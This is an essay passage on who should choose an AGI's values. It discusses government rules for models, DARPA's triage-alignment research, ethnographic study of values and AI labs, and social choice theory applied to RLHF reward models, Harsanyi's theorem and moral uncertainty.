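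The effect looks much weaker outside politics. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found American values persisting in Chinese models. This is compatible with the earlier result, because officials can write 500 questions about secession and martyrs, but it is much harder to test a model on the many everyday subjects where its training data supplies the values, such as how it advises a student who wants to leave her parents' town.

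Training a model to give the official answers is also easy to undo. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity needed only the model's weights, which DeepSeek had published. The people who hold a single programme's weights could retrain its system in the same way, even if it had passed an examination.

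### Matching a machine to chosen people

In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which experts disagree. Its main example is triage, in which a medic with too many casualties decides whom to treat first. The hardest cases have no agreed right answer, so DARPA's researchers use a person as the standard and ask whether a machine decides as that person would.

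Researchers first give experienced medics difficult scenarios and use their choices to estimate how strongly each medic shows certain attributes, such as willingness to take risks. Engineers then build a system that takes a set of those scores as its target and makes choices in new scenarios. The researchers score how closely its choices match the target. To find out whether experts would hand decisions over to the system, they also show experts choices made by people and machines, without saying which is which, and ask whom they would trust with the job.

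Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* and labelled the possible answers by six attributes, including fairness and moral desert. Moral desert means giving priority to people who are not to blame for what happened. If a drunk driver and the cyclist he hit are both bleeding badly, a medic who scores high on moral desert treats the cyclist first, while one who scores low ignores blame.

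Hu and colleagues told several openly available language models to decide like someone with a high or low score on an attribute, and checked how often each model picked the answer with the matching label. The instructions could steer the models' decisions without retraining. Results improved when the researchers asked each question repeatedly, sometimes with the opposite instruction, and treated any answer given under the opposite instruction as a vote against that option.

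The experiment used small models that chose from a short list of written options, while a real medic has to notice the casualties before ranking them. But it shows that engineers can make a value adjustable and measure whether the adjustment worked, which is far more than the Pentagon's clause or the procurement order does.

With this method, someone still has to choose whose profile the system should match. An army could choose its most admired surgeon, who might always treat her own side's soldiers before enemy wounded. The Geneva Conventions forbid that, because only medical urgency may decide the order of treatment. A system that copied her accurately would score well on alignment even though it broke the law. Someone also has to choose which attributes to measure, and the system will not match a person on any that are left out.

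Triage is a narrow job done by an established profession, so asking respected medics is a reasonable way to begin. A general system would need profiles for policing, diplomacy, education and thousands of other fields, and the public may not trust the people the government trusts in those fields.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The headline *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the Accord a constitution, which is also Anthropic's name for Claude's specification, but the two documents have little in common. Anthropic's lists principles that the model should weigh, such as privacy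 and political freedom.

Those terms govern how a company supervises itself. An auditor could use them to find that a company had ignored its own safety tests. They would give the auditor no grounds to object that its model was too individualist for users in Lagos or too obedient to generals, because those objections are about the goals the company chose. Basu sums up the terms as inviting companies to press ahead and police themselves, and that leaves the choice of values with their executives.

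### How far the cases carry over

In practice, the elected authority Hegseth argued for meant a few people in the executive branch, though his case for it was strong in principle. Hegseth wrote the "lawful uses" policy in a memorandum, Trump signed the procurement order, and officials and companies agreed on the Accord. Congress voted on none of these. It had passed the supply-chain laws, but it intended the older one, from 2010, to protect military systems from sabotage, and no one in Congress was considering a chatbot's principles at the time.

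Governments have also intervened on a few subjects and left the rest to developers. The Pentagon fought over two uses, the procurement order has two principles, and even China's 31 risks cover only a small part of what people ask a model. In a single programme, the same approach would leave most choices to the staff.

The exemptions are more worrying. The American order lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems, and China's rules do not cover AI that its developer keeps from the public. A secret state programme would fit both exemptions. So although these governments have written rules for the systems that citizens and ordinary officials use, those rules would not necessarily apply to the state's own most powerful model.

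None of the four cases shows what a government would write if it had to produce a whole specification itself. A state that can buy from eight companies has little reason to think hard about home-schooling or arranged marriage, while officials who ran the only frontier system might take more care. They might also consult people, as some AI companies have tried to. These are only the cases that became public, so a classified project could have handled an AI system's values much better or much worse.

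The Pentagon dispute is the closest of the four cases to a single programme, but Anthropic could refuse and sue only because it was a separate company. If the two limits had been in a government laboratory's specification, Hegseth could have ordered an employee to delete them, and the matter would probably never have reached Lin's court.

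## What could ethnographers contribute?

In 2024 a commenter on an online AI forum said that a Manhattan Project for AGI would arguably need an anthropologist to decide what "aligned" means. The commenter wasn't sure, and thought a philosophically inclined decision theorist, who would probably already be on staff, might be enough.

The remark was about Adam Russell. In April 2024 the commerce secretary had named him chief vision officer of the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body that was to develop guidelines for AI. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, as the institute's head of AI safety. ISI's *Adam Russell* lists Russell's doctorate in social anthropology from Oxford and first degree in cultural anthropology from Duke, and gives his nickname at DARPA as the "DARPAnthropologist".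 His programmes there were largely about predicting social behaviour and making social science more reliable. According to NIST's *Adam Russell* (2024), his job at the institute was to shape its strategy and explain it to outsiders, which is quite different from defining alignment. He now leads X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative through which the National Science Foundation plans to give large, multiyear awards to research teams in fields where it thinks American competitiveness matters most.

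The commenter imagined an anthropologist making the decision. Anthropologists are mainly trained to describe how people live, and a programme could use those descriptions without giving an anthropologist the decision.

### What months of watching can find

Ethnography is the anthropologist's main method. The researcher spends months, often a year or more, among the people she is studying, watching what they do, joining in where she can, talking to them and writing it all down. An introduction in The Conversation explains that she looks for the insider's perspective while trying to stay objective, and that "culture" covers what people do, think, say and feel. It mentions a 1956 spoof by the anthropologist Horace Miner, who described the magic and medicine of the "Nacirema" ("American" spelled backwards).

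Clifford Geertz, another American anthropologist, called the result "thick description". A camera records the same eyelid movement whether a boy is winking at a friend or has a twitch. A thin description reports the movement, and a thick one explains what he meant by it and how his friend would take it. Surveys of values are mostly thin. They can show that people in two countries rate honesty highly, but those people may disagree about what counts as a lie.

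Suppose a hospital uses the national AGI system to answer patients' questions. A 78-year-old woman has a cancer that will probably kill her within a year, and her son asks the system not to tell her.

The programme could consult a survey such as the one Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published in 1995, which covered 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles. Among European Americans, 87% thought doctors should tell a patient that she has metastatic cancer, compared with 47% of Korean Americans. If an engineer used these results to write a rule that the system should speak frankly to European Americans and consult the families of Korean Americans, the rule would be wrong for nearly half of the Korean Americans. The engineer also still wouldn't know what the people surveyed meant by "telling".

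In the early 1960s, the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss did long periods of fieldwork on hospital wards around San Francisco. Some patients knew they were dying, and so did the staff caring for them, but both acted as if they didn't know. Glaser and Strauss called this mutual pretence. A questionnaire would probably miss it, because asking a patient whether she knows she is dying would end the pretence.

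An ethnographer on the woman's ward might notice that she has given her rings to her granddaughters and never asks when she is going home. Her son says nobody has told her, but he has flown his brother in from abroad, and she can draw her own conclusions. The family of the man in the next bed made the same request, but he keeps asking the nurses why he is getting weaker, and they change the subject. Both families would tick the same box on a form, though one is protecting an understanding the patient shares and the other is deceiving a frightened man.

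The ethnographer would also learn who speaks for whom. The system has the son's view because he filled in the admission papers. His sister, who washes their mother every evening, may think their mother should be told but be unwilling to contradict him in front of strangers. Or the mother may have asked her son years ago to deal with bad news for her, in which case he is following her wishes.

Findings like these would change what the programme built. The system could ask each patient on admission how much she wants to know and whom the doctors should talk to, as some doctors already do. If she asked whether she was getting better, it could ask what was on her mind before offering a prognosis. But she might still ask outright whether she was dying. Somebody would have to decide beforehand whether her question takes priority over her son's request, and another six months of fieldwork on the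 ward would not settle that.

### The call for social scientists in 2019

AI researchers had asked social scientists for help before. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) started from a plan to align AI by asking people a great many questions about what they want and training a model on the answers. They saw that people answer such questions badly because they have biases, lack specialist knowledge, and respond differently when a question is reworded.

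They proposed experiments to find out how much this mattered. One method they wanted to test was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The language models of 2019 could not argue well enough, so people would play the AIs. The experiments would test whether the judges were good enough. Debate could help a judge who changes his mind when someone points out his bias, but it could lead one who enjoys having his prejudices confirmed to worse answers than he would reach alone.

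Their list of useful disciplines included psychology, economics, political science, neuroscience and law, but not anthropology. That fits their aim of running controlled experiments, mostly on the values of one person at a time. They did recognise that the right answer can be local, noting that when one player in a game entrusts money to another, the correct amount to hand back may depend on what their community expects.

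Irving and Askell also hoped that when people disagree, an AI system could usually fall back on doing nothing or refer the question to humans. This is difficult in the hospital case, because a system that says nothing to the mother has done what her son asked. Referring her question to a doctor is better, but that works only while there are doctors with time to answer.

Models can now argue in plain language, so the experiments no longer need people to stand in for them. Askell, a philosopher, later became the main author of Anthropic's constitution.

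### Fieldwork on the people who make and use AI

Some of the most useful fieldwork since then concerns data annotators, the people who label the examples AI systems learn from. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang described several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They found that annotators mostly applied categories handed down by clients and managers, and that both sides took this arrangement for granted. Earlier researchers had often blamed biased labels on the annotators' own prejudices. If people who rate chatbot answers also mostly apply the categories they are given, a programme could recruit raters from every region of the country and still get the values of whoever wrote their instructions.

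Researchers have also studied ethics staff inside technology companies, though *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) notes that few had looked at how companies put their published principles into practice. One exception it cites, by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, found that ethics work clashed with beliefs common in the industry, such as that technology can fix social problems and that the market should decide. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), studies have often described ethics teams in isolation from the rest of the company. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to learn how a value gets into a product, because product teams decide what to release.

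In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues did an ethnographic study of the AI safety community by observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings that the community is close-knit, has its own jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and has had a large influence on policy for its size. They also saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike. A national programme would probably recruit its alignment staff from this community, and people who share a vocabulary may not notice that people outside the community dispute the meaning of a word like "harm".

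Work with users is at an early stage. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) held workshops on AI research assistants, whose defaults often favour concise, persuasive writing and the habits of dominant academic traditions. The 12 participants came from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, but the researchers recruited them through their own academic contacts. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), which interviewed computer scientists working on fairness, acknowledges that its sample was too small to represent laboratories in general. It points out that interviews, unlike multiple-choice surveys, let people express mixed feelings, correct themselves and ask questions. But interviews and workshops mostly record what people say about their work, so a researcher who wants to know what they do has to observe them doing it.

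### Thick models of value

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) want to put some of this richness into a form that a machine can use. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, they propose using what they call thick models of value to align AI systems and institutions, such as markets and democracies, with what people value. Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute explained the idea on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*).

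Edelman objects that preferences only record a choice among options somebody else set. A shopper who picks one toothpaste over another reveals something about price and flavour, but very little about how she wants to live. Her reasons would carry most of the information, but nobody asks for them. Written principles can express anything, but a word such as "harmless" is so vague that whoever pushes hardest in a political argument can influence how the model interprets it. Edelman was talking about an early version of Anthropic's constitution, and the company has since published a much longer one that explains its terms.

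A thick model tries to specify what someone would have to communicate in order to convey a value or a norm. Edelman distinguishes these from tastes:

- If one person likes chocolate and another vanilla, neither minds. That is a taste.
- If someone drives on the wrong side of the road, everyone else minds. Driving on the right is a norm, and norms need other people to comply.
- A manager who is new to hiring might be glad to learn from someone who does it more wisely. What she would be learning is a value, in Edelman's sense.

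Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of the paper's lead authors, has modelled norms mathematically. A program observes people's behaviour, estimates what each of them is trying to achieve, and identifies moments when they set that goal aside, for instance to hold a door or stop at a red light. Regular patterns in those moments are the norms. Edelman suggests that a robot could learn the etiquette of a German sauna this way. He and his colleagues treat a value as a pattern of attention, meaning what a person reliably looks at when making a certain kind of choice. Two managers may hire the same candidate, one because she asked good questions and the other because she admitted a mistake, and a record of their preferences would show no difference between them.

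On the hospital ward, Tan's method would probably detect the rule that nobody mentions dying, because visitors often hold back what they want to say. It might not detect that the daughter thinks the rule is wrong, because she obeys it too. Edelman's approach of asking people for their reasons might reveal her view if she trusted the interviewer.

Rutt asked how the designers of such a scheme could avoid building in their own values. Edelman would check that it can express many values and norms that people already hold, and that it can't express things that are neither values nor norms. That would catch a scheme too narrow to describe humility, but the designers would still choose the test cases. Edelman also reports that people who begin a conversation with an AI by calling abortion murder will often, within minutes, give a very different account of what matters to them. The conversation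 may have uncovered what they cared about all along, but an AI interviewer can also lead people, and it would be hard to tell from transcripts alone which had happened.

### Anthropologists in wartime

Governments have hired anthropologists before to explain the values of other peoples, usually ones they were fighting. Ruth Benedict joined the US Office of War Information in 1943, and the following year her superiors asked her to study Japan. She had never been there and could not go, so she read novels, watched films and interviewed Japanese Americans. She based *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946) on that work.

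Benedict asked why Japanese soldiers who had been ready to die rather than surrender often helped the Americans once captured, even pointing out ammunition dumps. She explained it through Japanese ideas of obligation and honour. A captured man had lost his place in the life he had known, so he started another and tried to behave correctly in that one. Without this explanation, an American officer might have concluded that the soldiers' loyalty had been fake. Ethnographers hope to find cases like this, in which both countries prized loyalty but it led to behaviour that Americans had not predicted.

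Ruth Benedict was insightful, but her sources for *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* were weaker. The critic C. Douglas Lummis later argued that she had mistaken the ideology of a militarist government for the culture of a whole people. One of her main informants, Robert Hashima, was an American who had gone to school in Japan in the 1930s, when schools taught that ideology. The American government had then interned him in a camp, where it would have been difficult to refuse to help. The book still sold more than two million copies in Japan, so many Japanese readers evidently found value in it.

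Benedict and her colleagues advised against attacking the emperor in propaganda, and the United States did let him keep his throne, but their advice may have had little influence on that decision. Alexander Leighton, who led the team of social scientists studying Japanese morale, reported in 1945 that morale was breaking down, but his report had little apparent effect on policy. He later wrote that administrators use social science to support their policies rather than to inform them.

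In 2007 the US Army began attaching small teams that included social scientists, some of them anthropologists, to combat brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq. The teams, part of a programme called the Human Terrain System, interviewed local people and advised commanders. The Army hoped that officers who understood a village would make fewer enemies in it, and one colonel in Afghanistan credited his team with a 60% fall in combat operations. Outsiders could not check the figure, and many other things could have caused a fall. The Army closed the programme in 2014, after spending more than $700 million on it and after three of its social scientists had been killed.

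The executive board of the American Anthropological Association condemned the US Army's Human Terrain System in October 2007. It doubted that villagers could freely refuse to answer a researcher who arrived with armed soldiers. It also warned that commanders might use the answers to choose targets, and that anthropologists working elsewhere would come under suspicion. In 2009 a commission of the association concluded that research is not legitimate professional anthropology if its aims come from a military mission and it has no outside ethical review.

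Supporters replied that the Army would be in the villages anyway and would do more harm without understanding the people there. That argument has some force, and would in an AGI programme too. But the danger of misuse also carries over. Notes on whom a family listens to could help an AI system avoid offending them, but could equally help it persuade them to do what its operator wants. The Army needed a team in every district to collect such notes, while an AGI could apply them to millions of families at once.

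### Fieldwork inside a secret programme

An ethnographer might be most useful studying the programme itself. By taking notes in the room, they could record who made the small choices that never reach a committee, and why nobody objected. The Strategy Unit, part of Britain's health service, recommends describing an organisation's meetings this way to discover how people exercise power informally.

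In the late 1980s Hugh Gusterson studied the scientists at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Because he had no security clearance, he did much of the work in town, talking to staff in their homes and going to their churches. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he reported that weapons designers had generally thought about the ethics of their work and believed it prevented war. New recruits came to share that belief partly by working there. Outsiders could learn from his study why the staff seldom dissented, which counting their opinions would not have explained.

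Gusterson could publish because he was an outsider, but being an outsider also kept him from seeing the classified work. An AGI programme would probably give its ethnographer security clearance and then decide what she could publish. She would also struggle to protect the people she wrote about. A chapter in *Seeing Like an Anthropologist* omits the country, organisation and ethnic group from an account of fieldwork, to keep attention away from the individuals. Such omissions would not hide anyone in a country with only one AGI programme, and its director could easily work out which of six people on a team had criticised the rating instructions. Staff who knew that would have good reason to tell the ethnographer nothing useful. A separate body could employ her and keep her notes, but this would protect staff only if the director could not get access to the notes.

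Fieldwork is also slow. A year on one ward would teach the programme about one hospital, and thousands might be using the system before the ethnographer finished writing. AI interviewers can speed up part of the work. In December 2025 Anthropic reported on interviews that Claude had conducted with 1,250 professionals. About two-thirds described AI as mainly helping them with their work instead of doing it for them, but the company's records of how people use Claude showed a roughly even split. The records cover different people, so the comparison is loose. Still, ethnographers expect this sort of gap between what people say and what they do, and more interviews would not have revealed it.

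Even good findings may not influence the people in charge. The strategist Richard Hill, an anthropologist by training, told Powell in *Anthropologists at Work* that business audiences expect someone like him to be "interesting, but useless", because they trust numbers more. A programme director with a deadline could easily feel the same. If the director instead gave the anthropologist the power to decide, she would be one more unelected official, and her training would not equip her to judge whose values should win. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues point out in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* that formal methods for combining preferences cannot settle who should have a say. Fieldwork can't settle it either, because it can establish that a family treats the eldest son as its spokesman, but not whether the AI should do so.

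Anthropologists have faced a similar question as a profession. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association's board warned that the document might express only the values of Western Europe and America. In 1999 the association adopted its own declaration supporting human rights. Its members had decades of fieldwork to draw on at both dates, so an AGI programme that hired one to define "aligned" could have received either answer.

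## What could decision theorists contribute?

The forum commenter who suggested an anthropologist also wondered whether a philosophically inclined decision theorist would be enough. Decision theory studies how to choose well under uncertainty, and a programme would need it to settle how the system should act when it is unsure of the facts or of what is right. Many of the same specialists work on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The programme would need this to get from millions of conflicting opinions to one specification.

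### A question at RAND

Modern social choice theory grew out of a question about what a nation wants. In the summer of 1948, the economist Kenneth Arrow went to work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), he recalled that researchers there were applying game theory, the mathematics of strategic conflict, to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They gave each possible outcome a utility for each country, a number for how much that country valued it. This bothered the philosopher Olaf Helmer, because utility theory was about individuals, and the two countries "were not individuals".

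Arrow told Helmer that economists had already dealt with this using the social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one figure for society. Helmer asked him to write up an explanation. Arrow had never liked the utility numbers, so he started from people's rankings and looked for a rule to combine them. He already knew that majority voting could go wrong, so he tried other rules. Within a few weeks, he saw how to prove that no rule would do everything he wanted. This account is Arrow's own, given 38 years later, when he could not remember every rule he had tried, but RAND (2017) also traces his dissertation to conversations there that summer.

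An official who tells an AGI to serve the national interest has Helmer's problem, and Arrow's result limits how she can solve it.

### What Arrow proved

Suppose three officials rank three draft specifications, A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever draft they adopt, a majority would prefer a different one.

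Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could avoid this. He wanted it to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states in their modern form:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
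- The collective ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank A against B, and their opinions of C make no difference. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

He proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five.

The theorem doesn't show that the will of the people is an illusion, although some people, following the political scientist William Riker, have concluded that it is. If there are only two options, majority voting meets every condition. It also works when people's preferences have a suitable pattern. Suppose the drafts differ only in how readily the system refuses requests, and each voter has a favourite point on that scale and likes a draft less the further it is from that point. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then gives a proper ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Discussion sometimes moves people's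 preferences closer to such a pattern. But a whole specification covers obedience, privacy, frankness and much else, and people who agree about one may disagree about another.

Another way out is to give up the independence condition. Arrow admitted that he "might have been more disturbed" if he had realised how crucial it was, and *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls it "an unfortunate idea". In the 2000 American presidential election, the condition would have required the collective ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

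A programme could also ask people how strong their preferences are, which Arrow's rankings leave out. Arrow saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's.

### A vote on three specifications

Giving up independence has a price. Return to the dying woman whose son doesn't want her told, and suppose she asks the hospital's AI system outright whether she is dying. Under specification A, the system answers truthfully. Under B, it passes the question to a doctor. Under C, it does as the family asks. The programme gets rankings from 100 people:

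| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | C | A |

A would beat either rival head-to-head by 55 votes to 45. But the programme uses the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. B wins with 145 points, against 110 for A and 45 for C. If the programme removes C and counts again, A wins.

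Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Adding C matters because 45 people place it between B and A, which doubles B's advantage over A on their ballots. The other 55 place C last, which leaves A's advantage over B on their ballots unchanged. An official who wanted B could therefore get it by adding C to the list, without tampering with any votes.

No voter ranks B last, and 45 rank A last, so a committee that wanted an option everyone could accept might well choose B, while one that believed in majority rule would choose A.

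Voters can use the same trick. Suppose the 45 really prefer A to C. If everyone voted honestly, A would beat B by 155 points to 145, but the 45 can make B win by pretending that A is the worst option. If the 55 see this coming, they can pretend that B is the worst. A then wins with 110 points, but C, which every voter actually considers the worst option, comes second with 100, ahead of B with 90.

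In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule for picking one winner from three or more options without using chance either has a dictator or sometimes rewards voters for lying about their preferences. A rule that uses chance can avoid both problems. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts her favourite, as its main example of a rule that nobody can manipulate. Here it would give A a 55% chance. A government might find it hard to defend settling its only AGI's specification by lottery.

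Even honest voters and a fixed list of options don't settle the matter. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known rules each choose a different winner:

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Adds up points for each place | C, B, A |
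| Instant runoff | Eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Compares options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority if there is a cycle | B, C, A |

### The vote inside RLHF

A programme that never held a vote on its specification would probably still hold one during training. In RLHF, a developer shows a rater two answers to the same request and records which one she prefers. After many thousands of these comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then trains the system towards high-scoring answers. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at

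e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where *u* is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

This formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters actually want different things, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is how often raters prefer it to the alternatives, on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

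*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank answers by their actual average win rates. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

If the 100 voters were raters, A would win 55% of its comparisons, B 72.5% and C 22.5%. RLHF would train the hospital's system to pass the woman's question to a doctor, although most of the raters wanted it to tell her the truth.

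In RLHF, the model usually generates the answers that raters compare, so it largely determines which options they can choose between. Halpern and colleagues warn that models often produce many versions of the same answer. If the hospital's model wrote five wordings of C for every one wording of A and one of B, B's win rate would rise from 72.5% to about 91%, while A's would stay at 55%. Researchers have found a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

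The result would reverse if developers replaced the raters' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training, as many do. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it now comes first. An engineer could therefore change what the system tells dying patients while thinking she was only cleaning up the data.

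*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training formula a "hidden ballot box". Real training also doesn't meet the conditions of the Borda result, and the results are sometimes worse. A real reward model can't score each answer separately, because it has to judge unrated answers by their resemblance to rated ones. Researchers have proved that such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater preferred. This violates the least controversial of Arrow's conditions, though the proof doesn't establish how often it happens. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is part of an effort to make training satisfy such conditions.

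Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose their voting rule deliberately, and to ask who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect this to produce fairer systems, more accurate answers on factual questions and wider public acceptance. Training on a written constitution raises the same question of who takes part, because somebody has to decide who contributes to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the judgements of unrepresentative contractors does not reflect society's preferences, whichever rule combines those judgements.

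### What comparisons leave out

Neither a majority vote nor a Borda count measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 users in 100 find the information a slight nuisance and lose one point of utility each, while the other 20 gain 50 points each because they can now afford college. Mentioning the grant then does far more good than harm, but the 80 outvote the 20, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

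Researchers have proved that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. They don't think this is always bad, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the loss can get. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained system delivers. With a distortion of 5, users could get as little as a fifth of the achievable average utility. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a parameter, β, sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If β is 10, someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 picks the better one about 73% of the time.

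| Method | Distortion if training can change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, and can be unlimited |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method that gets one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

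The right-hand column is closer to normal practice, because developers usually limit how far training can move a model. Nash learning doesn't use the scores. Instead, it looks for a system whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time over those of any other system. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, it mixes several answers.

Some loss is unavoidable because strong and very strong preferences lead to nearly the same choices in comparisons. With β at 10, a person picks the better answer 99.3% of the time when the gap in value is 0.5, and 99.995% of the time when it is 1. The loss figures are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't predict how a real system would do, but they do give a programme a reason to try Nash learning.

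Asking each rater for more than one comparison also helps. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues report that detecting such a difference takes at least two comparisons per rater, and that two are enough under fairly mild assumptions. A decision theorist could point this out before the programme spent its whole budget on single comparisons.

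### Harsanyi's sum

Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as the goal. The best-known argument for that goal is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves sets out its three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person's good must follow expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The overall good must follow the same theory. Finally, one gamble must be better overall than another if it is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else. Harsanyi proved that if these conditions hold, the overall good is a sum of individual utilities.

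The theorem leaves open how much each person counts. Suppose a farmer gets a utility of 1 from specification X and 0 from Y, while a teacher gets 0 from X and 1 from Y. X and Y have equal totals. But expected utility theory doesn't fix the scale of anyone's utilities, so the programme could triple all the teacher's numbers without changing the choices they describe. Y would then win by 3 to 1.

If the programme set everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1, a man who mildly prefers one wording to another would count as much as a woman who could go to prison because of the wrong wording.

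The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also doubted that these utilities measure well-being, because they come from choices between gambles. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory provided one, so the dispute is mostly about words. She leaves aside how to compare one person's well-being with another's, which a programme would most need to know.

The condition about everybody's agreement is also less compelling than it looks, because people can agree for incompatible reasons. A general might support an AGI programme because he is sure it will work and win the next war, while a pacifist might support it because she is sure it will fail and bankrupt the army. One of them is wrong, so it would be odd to treat their agreement as proof that the programme is a good idea. Harsanyi avoids this problem by assuming that everyone faces gambles with the same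 known probabilities, but much of the disagreement about AGI is over those probabilities.

Even so, the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* draws practical advice from the theorem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to build an AI that does what people would want if they knew more. It argues that designers should probably give up any extra term for equality.

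### Acting when unsure what is right

A system also needs a policy for moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what is right rather than about the facts. Suppose the programme's staff think there is an 80% chance that respecting the son's wishes is right, and a 20% chance that it seriously wrongs his mother.

If they had the system act on the view they find most likely, it would keep the secret, but this ignores how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers such as William MacAskill have explored treating moral doubt like doubt about the weather, by weighing the stakes on each view. If keeping the secret scores +1 on the likelier view and −10 on the other, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and the system should answer truthfully. If it scores only −3 on the other view, the expected score is +0.2, and the system should keep the secret.

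Neither moral view includes a way to convert its values into the other's, so somebody has to choose between −10 and −3. This is the same problem as Harsanyi's missing weight, with moral views in place of people. Fanaticism is also a danger, since a view that the staff think is 99% likely to be false can still outweigh every other view if the values it assigns are large enough.

MacAskill has suggested using the Borda count for views that only rank actions, weighting each view by its likelihood. This avoids the exchange rate, but whoever lists the possible actions can influence the result, as the official did by adding C.

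### A machine that others can predict

Decision theorists disagree about the more basic question of what it means for an action to have good results. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and made famous by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. There are two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one. You may take only the closed box, or both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time guessed your choice, and put $1 million in the closed box only if he expected you to take that box alone.

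Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends the action that has the best effects. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more, so it recommends taking both. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

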